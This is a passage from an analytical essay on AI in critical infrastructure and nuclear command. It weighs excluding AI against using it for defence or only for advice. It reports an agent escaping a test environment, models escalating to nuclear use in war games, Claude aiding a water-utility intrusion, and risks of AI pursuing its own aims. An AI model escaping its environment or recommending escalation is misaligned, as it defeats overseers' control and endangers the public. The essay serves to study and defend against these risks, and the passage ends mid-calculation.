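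Automation removes this independence from the bottom up. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, which replace pilots who might have hesitated or refused. A lead drone can then take over dividing an objective among the others, which moves the nearest human up a level. If this continued, one person would command a network of machines that carried out every order, and anyone who took control at the top would control the whole force. Torges considers three ways this could happen: an outside attacker could hack the system, an insider could stage a coup, or the AI could make a catastrophic mistake or pursue aims of its own. The danger starts long before full automation, because it rises as fewer points control a decisive share of the force.

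However, Torges does not conclude that armed forces must exclude AI, and instead recommends three safeguards borrowed from nuclear command. Cryptography and hardened systems would ensure that machines act only on genuine orders. Limiting how much of the force any one point controls and avoiding shared weaknesses would keep a breach from spreading. Finally, either committing the force would require more than one party, or those lower down could refuse an unlawful order. Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two safeguards, which protect their control, but often to resist the third, which restricts it.

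Using machines with different designs is an alternative to exclusion. After the June 1980 alarms, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Models from different developers might offer similar protection, though they could share flaws if their training data overlap. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who share models lose the variety of judgement that would let them notice what the models miss. People share weaknesses too, especially if they follow the same checklist, but an armed force that replaces them with one model gives up whatever variety they had.

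### Putting the worst outcomes out of digital reach

Engineers were removing dangerous functions from networks before advanced AI became a widespread concern. The best-known example of the danger is the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015. The attackers took over control-room computers at three regional power companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Power returned within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

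Manual switching worked because the old equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. Crews also restored power quickly because the attackers had left the heavy equipment largely intact. Replacing large transformers would have taken longer.

The attack inspired the US Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in December 2019 as part of a defence law. It created a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories would work with volunteer energy companies to find weaknesses and study ways to isolate the most critical systems. The methods to be studied included analog and other non-digital controls, purpose-built devices and physical controls that a person operates. The Act paid for research and called for a national strategy, but it did not oblige any utility to replace a digital control.

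Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has turned the same idea into a method, consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker will get into any network they target, as the Idaho National Laboratory explains. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023) divides the work into four phases. A steam turbine in a power station can serve as an example:

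1. Consequence prioritisation. Managers and engineers list the events the organisation could not tolerate and rank them by severity. At the top might be a turbine that spins so fast that it breaks apart, leaving a city short of power for months.
2. System-of-systems analysis. The team maps everything that could contribute to the event, including speed sensors, controllers, software updates, suppliers and maintenance staff.
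3. Consequence-based targeting. The team plans the sabotage as an attacker would. One route might run from a supplier's laptop to the turbine controller, where the attacker turns off the electronic speed limit and opens the steam valve.
4. Mitigations and protections. Engineers block the route, preferably by making the event physically impossible. They might fit a spring-loaded bolt that flies outwards when the shaft turns too fast and trips the steam valve shut. Where they cannot remove a danger, they add tripwires to reveal an attack early.

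The bolt contains no software, so a remote attacker cannot reprogram it, however capable their AI is. The plant can keep its digital controller for everyday work, because the controller is no longer the only thing preventing a disaster. The laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) describes the general aim as deciding what a company must fully safeguard and using proven engineering to isolate it.

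The laboratory now applies this reasoning to frontier models, the most capable AI models available. In the 2026 article *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson, one of the laboratory's portfolio managers, starts from Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Steffenson argues that for three decades attackers have innovated and defenders have caught up, which works only while defenders can still close the gap. AI widens the gap faster and gives many more people skills that once required a state's resources. Functions that must not fail should therefore not depend entirely on defenders keeping up with attackers.

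Steffenson wants to limit the damage a successful attack can do, while keeping ordinary cyber defence and without disconnecting everything. He also argues that redesign is becoming better value because it is a one-time investment, while the cost of continuous defence keeps rising, but the article gives no figures. The case is strong for keeping the worst failures beyond the reach of an attacker's AI, but much weaker for excluding a forecasting model that only reads exported data.

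Arms-control writers want similar barriers in nuclear command. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) cites a breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. It concludes that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though the incident did not show that a language model could penetrate nuclear command. It calls for layered "firebreaks" to keep AI tools away from data and functions beyond their authorised role. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes that nuclear powers hold technical talks on automatic firebreaks that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The main appeal of exclusion while alignment remains unsolved is that a firebreak works whether a model is misaligned, hijacked or wrong.

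### Who answers for a decision

If an AI recommends a disastrous action, the developer can blame the operator, the operator can blame the model, and the commander can blame both. Excluding AI removes this confusion about responsibility, at least in principle. The European Leadership Network calls for repeated reviews of nuclear systems to check whether responsibility remains clearly assigned as states introduce AI. Naming a responsible person is not enough. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that someone who must approve a thousand targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. That person would take the blame without having had a real choice.

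However, responsibility can be muddled without AI. Hart and Goldwater found that three US Air Force commands shared management of the missile warning system in 1980, while a fourth developed its equipment. After the 1983 alarm, Soviet investigators pressed Petrov about not writing down events as they happened. He received no official recognition and later explained that, if he had, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the faulty system. An organisation could also use AI and still make one person answer for each decision, so muddled responsibility is the weakest of the four arguments for a complete ban, though it is a better reason to keep AI away from the final decision.

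### Acting through people, and relying on them

A very capable AI might be able to disrupt a critical system without being connected to it. It could persuade a technician to change a setting, impersonate a manager or tamper with a supplier's software before the equipment arrives. People have carried malicious software into isolated systems before. An AI could also fake evidence of an attack that reaches a president through ordinary news and messages, which an exclusion zone can't fully cover.

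Consequence-driven engineering partly answers this objection. Its users assume that capable opponents are already inside and may have gone unnoticed for a long time, as Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* notes. The turbine's bolt still works if the supplier's software is corrupt or a manager's instructions are fake. If an action needs several people, an AI must deceive all of them, and any of them may become suspicious and check with the others. Exclusion therefore makes misuse slower and harder, but not impossible. Only the strictest rung of the ladder also guards against flaws left by AI used at design time.

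The other objection is that people make serious mistakes too. In June 1980 officers had direct evidence that no missiles were coming, yet they gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. On 6 June, although NORAD knew about the fault, SAC sent its crews to their planes again and kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the duty officers' conference had ended. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees nothing, because people follow their checklists and the assumptions behind them.

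Supporters of exclusion can reply that armed forces have had decades to build safeguards around human error, and that people have rejected every false alarm so far. But real attacks are so rare that this record doesn't show whether the same officers would recognise one, and Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms might lead them to ignore a real attack. The officers also already depended on computers, which Hart and Goldwater judged essential to missile warning.

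The Soviet case suggests that the time available to check a warning can matter more than whether a person or a machine evaluates it. Soviet leaders planned to retaliate only after the first explosions, so a false alarm alone was unlikely to start a war. Podvig considers the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it more important than the sophistication of its technology. A government that excluded AI but still planned to launch within minutes of a warning would leave its officers very little time to catch an error.

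## The case for AI-based defence

Supporters of AI-based defence argue that excluding AI limits only the defenders. A power company can keep AI out of its own network, but it cannot stop an intruder from using AI to attack that network. Without AI, defenders would have to read alarms, find flaws and write fixes themselves during an attack that moved faster than people can work. Old industrial software also has many undiscovered flaws, and people working without AI may not find them before an attacker's model does.

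How much defensive AI conflicts with exclusion depends on its task. A model can search for flaws in a copy of the software, on a computer with no connection to the plant. Detecting intrusions requires data from the live network, and responding to them requires the power to block connections or shut down accounts. Most of the public evidence is about finding flaws, the task that conflicts least with exclusion.

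### What attackers can do with AI

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Steffenson's warning, on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found software flaws that the developers had not known about, most of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. These examples support the claim that AI can find flaws that older methods miss.

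Anthropic sells its models, so outside tests are better evidence of what they can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and a simulated attack on a company network. It estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of those puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

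The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focused on OT. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. About a month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10, according to an institute follow-up quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster trend.

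The simulations were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

An intrusion in Mexico gives some idea of how attackers use commercial models. In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the business network of the water utility that serves Monterrey. Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the data the intruder collected. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, found that Claude identified a server linking the business network to industrial systems and picked it out as a valuable target. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in operational technology (OT).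 Attempts to get through that server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the OT network.

AI helped this intruder mainly by saving time and supplying knowledge. It cut days or weeks of work to hours, but it used known techniques and added no new ability to manipulate industrial equipment. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 built on existing methods and were not fully autonomous. Dragos, which sells monitoring and detection services, concludes that owners need these as well as barriers. But its account of the attack supports a firm boundary around OT at least as well, because the boundary held and Dragos does not credit defensive AI with stopping the attack.

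### How long defenders have

Defenders need to fix a flaw before an attacker uses it, and several measures suggest they have less time than they used to. Google's researchers track the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figures since 2018. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) instead counts from the day a flaw appears in the public register. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) measures how long criminals who break into a network take to pass their access to a second group, which may then install ransomware.

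| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to first attack (Help Net Security) | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | An estimated −7 days in 2025 |
| Median time from publication to known attack (Garrity) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Share of attacked flaws that attackers used by publication day (Garrity) | 29% in 2025 | 23% in the first half of 2026 |
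| Median time from break-in to hand-off (Kutscher) | More than 8 hours in 2022 | 22 seconds in 2025 |

A negative time means attackers, on average, struck before a patch existed. Faster patching cannot solve that problem, so defenders need to find the flaws first, which is a good reason to search for them with AI. The 22-second hand-off is a reason to automate the response as well, since no control-room team could react that quickly.

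But AI did not cause most of these changes. By 2024, attacks already came before patches on average, and even the best models could then barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. The hand-off became faster because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher, of Google's security firm Mandiant, says that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI and that most still came from basic human and system failures.

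The figures for 2026 are mixed. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, a number similar to earlier years, even though the number of published flaws had risen 45% in six months. Attackers may need longer to use the new ones. In June, CISA warned only that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack.

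### What defenders have found

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for AI systems that find and fix flaws, without human help, in open-source code used in critical infrastructure. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA. They also found 18 real flaws. The contest shows that AI can write fixes cheaply when it has the source code and a way to test its work, but the owner of an old industrial controller may not have these.

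Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had a similar model. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By 22 May 2026, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

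Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them severe. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the severe ones and found that 91% were real but only 62% were severe. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a wider gap about five months into the project, when Claude had rated 92% of flaws as high or critical and the software's maintainers had rated only 51% of the same flaws that way. The model is therefore better at finding flaws than at judging their severity, and a plant manager needs to know that a flaw is both real and severe before stopping production to repair it.

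The security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, he denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right about the other models, the case for AI-based defence becomes stronger, because attackers could already use equally capable models.

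Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, show how AI can make a neglected bug an urgent threat. Researchers reported the bugs in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody knew how to exploit them. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif used AI to build working attacks in 2026 and warned the PHP Foundation. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) attributes the episode to long-standing technical debt. An attacker with a similar model could have found the same attacks and kept them secret.

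PHP released emergency patches on 21 October. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported OpenAI's statement that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But the defenders' lead was short, and several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. Website owners around the world rushed to install the patches. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, later asked whether the industry had overreacted. Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

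### Finding flaws is not fixing them

The PHP race went fairly well because website owners could install a patch within hours. Few industrial operators can do that. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) explains that owners usually can't take physical systems offline easily, and the equipment is often old and under the vendor's control. A patch for a pump controller may have to wait for the next planned shutdown.

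Even for ordinary software, fixes lag far behind discoveries. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Months later, Garrity counted 26,153 findings. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 of them as fixed, and its dashboard listed 421. Most of the rest had not reached a maintainer because people had to check them first.

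Owners are also slow to install the patches that do exist. According to Verizon figures reported by CyberScoop, organisations in 2025 fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, it could make infrastructure less safe for a while, especially if the details leak or attackers find the same flaws.

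Supporters of AI-based defence reply that AI can help with the repairs too. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Companies that own their code can move faster than volunteer maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-scanning product, customers used one of the company's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. AI can also rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. For industrial equipment, though, someone would still have to test the new program and install it in a working plant.

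Owners can also put off fixing most flaws. CISA (2026) now requires US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous ones quickly and lets them defer the rest. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The backlog is therefore much less alarming. AI could do some of the sorting, but people would need to check its work because Claude tends to overrate severity.

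### Who gets the tools

Project Glasswing initially favoured technology and finance companies. Industrial equipment makers and their trade groups complained that it had left out a part of critical infrastructure that hackers often target, according to Nextgov/FCW. CISA, which many infrastructure owners rely on for advice, had no access either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency had also lost more than a third of its staff. CISA had the model by June, but the White House had not given the agency clear rules for using it, an official told Defense One (2026).

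In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and health care. In October it began letting qualifying security professionals apply to use its newer models with fewer restrictions on cyber work.

Small utilities would benefit most from better defences, but they may still be unable to use these tools. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) suggested that Mythos Preview could bring large security gains to water systems and gas suppliers that had struggled to update their technology. But a former CISA employee points out in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that rural electric cooperatives and small water utilities often have no security team to run such a model.

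A small utility can benefit from AI-based defence without running the model itself. It buys controllers and software from the same vendors as larger utilities, so a vendor that finds and fixes a flaw can protect all its customers. Many of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June maintain code that others rely on. This approach doesn't work for equipment that a vendor no longer supports, and someone at the utility still has to install the update.

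### Giving a defensive AI access

An AI that watches for intruders has to see much of a network's activity. If it also responds to them, it needs powers that an attacker would want. Someone who took it over could hide an intrusion, lock out staff or disconnect equipment. Garrity found that attackers exploited security tools faster than most other kinds of software in the first half of 2026, probably because these tools are widespread and have a lot of access. Attackers had also begun to exploit AI products, including agents, for similar reasons.

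A defensive AI could cause harm without any attacker, through the kind of error that supporters of exclusion fear. For example, a model at a water utility might mistake an engineer's emergency work for an intrusion and cut the engineer's connection. The pumps would keep running at their last settings, and nobody could change them remotely.

Owners can reduce this risk by keeping the model on the third rung of the ladder, outside the plant and behind a data diode. The main disadvantage is that people then have to carry out the response, which is slower and so loses some of the speed that made AI-based defence attractive.

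A sensible compromise would be to let AI respond automatically to attacks on the business network, where wrongly blocking an account is usually only a nuisance, and to keep people in charge of the plant's controls. In Monterrey, the intruder worked on the business network before trying to reach the industrial one. An automatic defence on the business network might have ended the attack earlier without needing access to any pumps. The compromise would not help against someone who reached the industrial network by another route, such as a supplier's laptop.

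### Proofs for software that runs without AI

AI can also strengthen a system before anyone installs it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem, and described the results in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude sometimes had to patch bugs before it could prove that the code was secure.

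This kind of proof starts with a precise statement about a program, for example that it never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Claude then writes a proof that the code satisfies the statement, and a separate program that contains no AI checks every logical step and rejects the proof if it is faulty. Engineers therefore do not have to trust Claude's reasoning, but they still have to make sure that the statement matches what they meant. The proof covers every input that the statement describes, not only the inputs that someone tested.

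Engineers have known for decades how to prove that code meets its specification, but they have seldom done so because it takes too much labour. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. If AI greatly reduces that labour, makers of industrial controllers could prove the correctness of code that was previously only tested.

This AI is used only at design time, so a strict ban on AI at run time would allow it. Once the proof has passed, the library runs as ordinary fixed code with no connection to the model. Only the top rung of the ladder would rule out this use. Supporters of exclusion who worry about the limits of testing have good reason to want these proofs.

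The new proofs have limits. One shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, but it covers only single-threaded programs and inputs up to a set size. A proof also can't stop an intruder from misusing software that works correctly. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers opened circuit breakers from the power companies' own control-room computers, so even flawless breaker software would have carried out their commands.

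### The case for AI in nuclear command

In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, made a similar case for AI in NC3. He argued that AI was necessary because of growing threats, an overwhelming amount of sensor data and the danger of cyberattacks. Satellites and radars can produce more data than analysts can read during a crisis, and a model that sorted the data quickly could leave the president more time to think. Defenders could also use AI to find flaws in NC3's computers before an enemy does.

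The cyber part of this argument is easier to accept because engineers can search a copy of the software for flaws without connecting a model to a warning display. Sorting sensor data is riskier because it changes what officers see, and in 1980 officers caught a false alarm partly because the raw numbers looked wrong. The time saved also matters more when leaders have less of it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that they may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning of an attack, but days or weeks in other cases. A government could therefore gain time by changing its launch plans instead of adding AI.

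*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) argues that the US military should use AI to understand how a conflict might escalate. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, imagines a model that combines Chinese leaders' profiles, goals and forces to estimate how China would respond to an American strike. After a conventional attack on a naval base on Hainan island, for example, the model might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

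Cotton and Peters would leave the launch decision to humans, and neither proposes automated retaliation. Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Peters says people should never let AI choose military actions or targets, and cites a study from King's College London in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts.

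Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI models if they can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can. But this is hard to verify, because nuclear-armed powers have rarely fought each other and forecasts can be checked against very few real cases. A commander would have no good way to tell whether a predicted 2% risk of an enemy strike on Hawaii was really 2% or 20%, and might order an attack because the lower figure seemed acceptable.

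## The case for AI that advises but does not act

Supporters of advisory use want AI to help with analysis while people keep making the decisions, with fixed safeguards that prevent a model from acting by itself. This position is closest to current official policy, since neither the nuclear powers' promises nor CISA's guidance rules out AI advice.

The position accepts a strong point from each side. One machine error should never be enough to cause a disaster, and people cannot read all the data modern sensors produce. But the arrangement depends on the person who decides, and someone who learns about a situation only through a model may have no grounds for rejecting its recommendation.

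### What an adviser could add

Early warning of a missile attack is the most contested use. US operators already rely on partly automated systems to detect and track launches, but they interpret the results themselves. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help them. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Operators could then dismiss false tracks sooner. A model could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect odd readings that point to a broken sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so detecting faults might prevent others. Agahi adds that a model may lack the political and military context to tell whether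 a real launch is a threat.

Armed forces already use AI advice in conventional war. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Twenty people cannot check for themselves everything that the larger cell used to work out.

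*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) gives criteria for separating safer uses of AI from riskier ones. The safer uses have low stakes, and companies already pursue similar commercial uses. People have time to review the output and clear criteria for judging it. If the model fails, operators can isolate it and limit the damage. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions. Interpreting a missile warning meets few of them, because the stakes are extreme, officers may have only minutes, and engineers have no real attack to test the model on.

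By the same criteria, much advisory use on the power grid looks fairly safe. A dispatcher can compare each forecast of the next day's demand with the actual demand. After a few months, the dispatcher will have a good idea of when to distrust the model, while a warning officer gets no such practice with real attacks.

### Safeguards around an adviser

Human approval is the basic safeguard, and it is strongest when a person has to enter the command.

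Arms-control writers have proposed firebreaks for nuclear command that would block AI-enabled steps towards escalation. Such firebreaks could matter just as much outside nuclear command. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the enemy also uses those satellites for its nuclear forces, it might see the attack as a strategic threat. The firebreak could be a fixed list of satellites that no automated system may target, stored in hardware that the AI cannot change. The list would not stop a commander whom the AI had persuaded to order the attack.

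In a fail-safe review, independent experts periodically examine nuclear and related systems to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls for a new generation of these reviews. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but AI may undermine both assumptions.

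A review could include testing people and models together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes testing models with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. This would be more useful than an accuracy score, since a model that performs well alone may still mislead an exhausted officer. Reviewers could also trace each warning to its source, which might show that two apparently separate reports came from one model. However, their findings could soon go out of date, because a vendor can change the model in an update.

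The remaining safeguard is manual operation, which let Ukrainian crews restore power in 2015. With an advisory system, staff can switch the model off, read the instruments themselves and carry on. Staff who follow a model every day may lose the skills to do this, so manual operation needs regular practice.

### Experiments on automation bias

These safeguards help much less if people approve bad advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied responses to AI advice among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a plane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden planes, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed team member and could change their answer. The researchers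 described this adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people overconfident in AI. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice, which is sometimes sensible, rather than automation bias.

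Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and this time separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. The AI was right about half the time, so these percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated the chance of following it at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

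Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description hardly affected the public. The cadets' response is sensible if the label is honest, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to accuracy. A vendor's exaggerated claims could mislead real officers in the same way.

The results do not prove that military training caused the difference. The two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of planes during practice compared with 52% for the public, although the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The surveys also could not reproduce the stress of a real crisis.

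People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's good advice. Kahn and colleagues found this in about 45% of rounds in both groups, but the figure is probably too high. Their total matches the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which participants had nothing to change because the advice agreed with their first answer.

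People have died both when operators relied too much on automated systems and when they rejected correct information from them. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missile systems killed three people, partly because the automatic identification failed and the military's normal practice was to rely on the automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their computer's correct identification of it as civilian.

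Making a model more accurate does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Early-warning officers would have good reason to trust a model that had been right every day for ten years, so they would probably still trust it when it was wrong.

### War games with language models

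Automation bias is more dangerous if the advice is often bad. War games give some evidence of what language models might advise, though the models tested are now long out of date. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of eight imaginary nations in games that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common and that violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options.

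*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the King's College London experiment that Peters cited. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

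The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. They reached full strategic war three times, twice because of a simulated accident. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved a concession.

The 95% figure is weak evidence about advisers because the models played leaders, one side had to lose, and there were no human players for comparison. The effect of deadlines is more informative. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem much more restrained than it was.

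Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to advisory use by asking models to recommend a course of action. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actual use in less than 2%. The rate for threats or use ranged from 10% when the models advised the United States to 31% when they advised North Korea, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. The study had no human answers for comparison, so its results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than officers would be.

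The advice was also unstable. The researchers asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, the same model gave at least one nuclear and one non-nuclear recommendation. Part of this variation probably came from a setting that adds randomness to the answers, which an operator could turn down. But steadier advice is not always safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

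Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that even the language of a question can change a model's advice. Nine models advised a fictional nuclear power on the last move of a game against a country that could not retaliate. The models were told that their leaders expected to win and that launching would guarantee victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. In one version, the nuclear power was going to win anyway, but five of the models still launched in at least 79% of their English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its English runs and in none of its Japanese ones. Because the game rewarded launching, the high rates are poor evidence about real crises. The gap between languages is more worrying, since two allied staffs could describe the same crisis to the same model in different languages and get opposite recommendations.

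None of these war games had a person deciding whether to follow a model's advice. The aircraft experiments did, but the advice was only a choice between friend and enemy. How officers would treat a detailed, persuasive recommendation for a nuclear threat is still unknown.

### One AI behind two alarms

People can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. The numbers in the following example do not describe any real warning system.

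Suppose that a sensor checks for an attack a billion times, and that the chance of an attack at each check is one in a million. The sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 checks when there is no attack. Over the billion checks there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 999. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm means a real attack is therefore:

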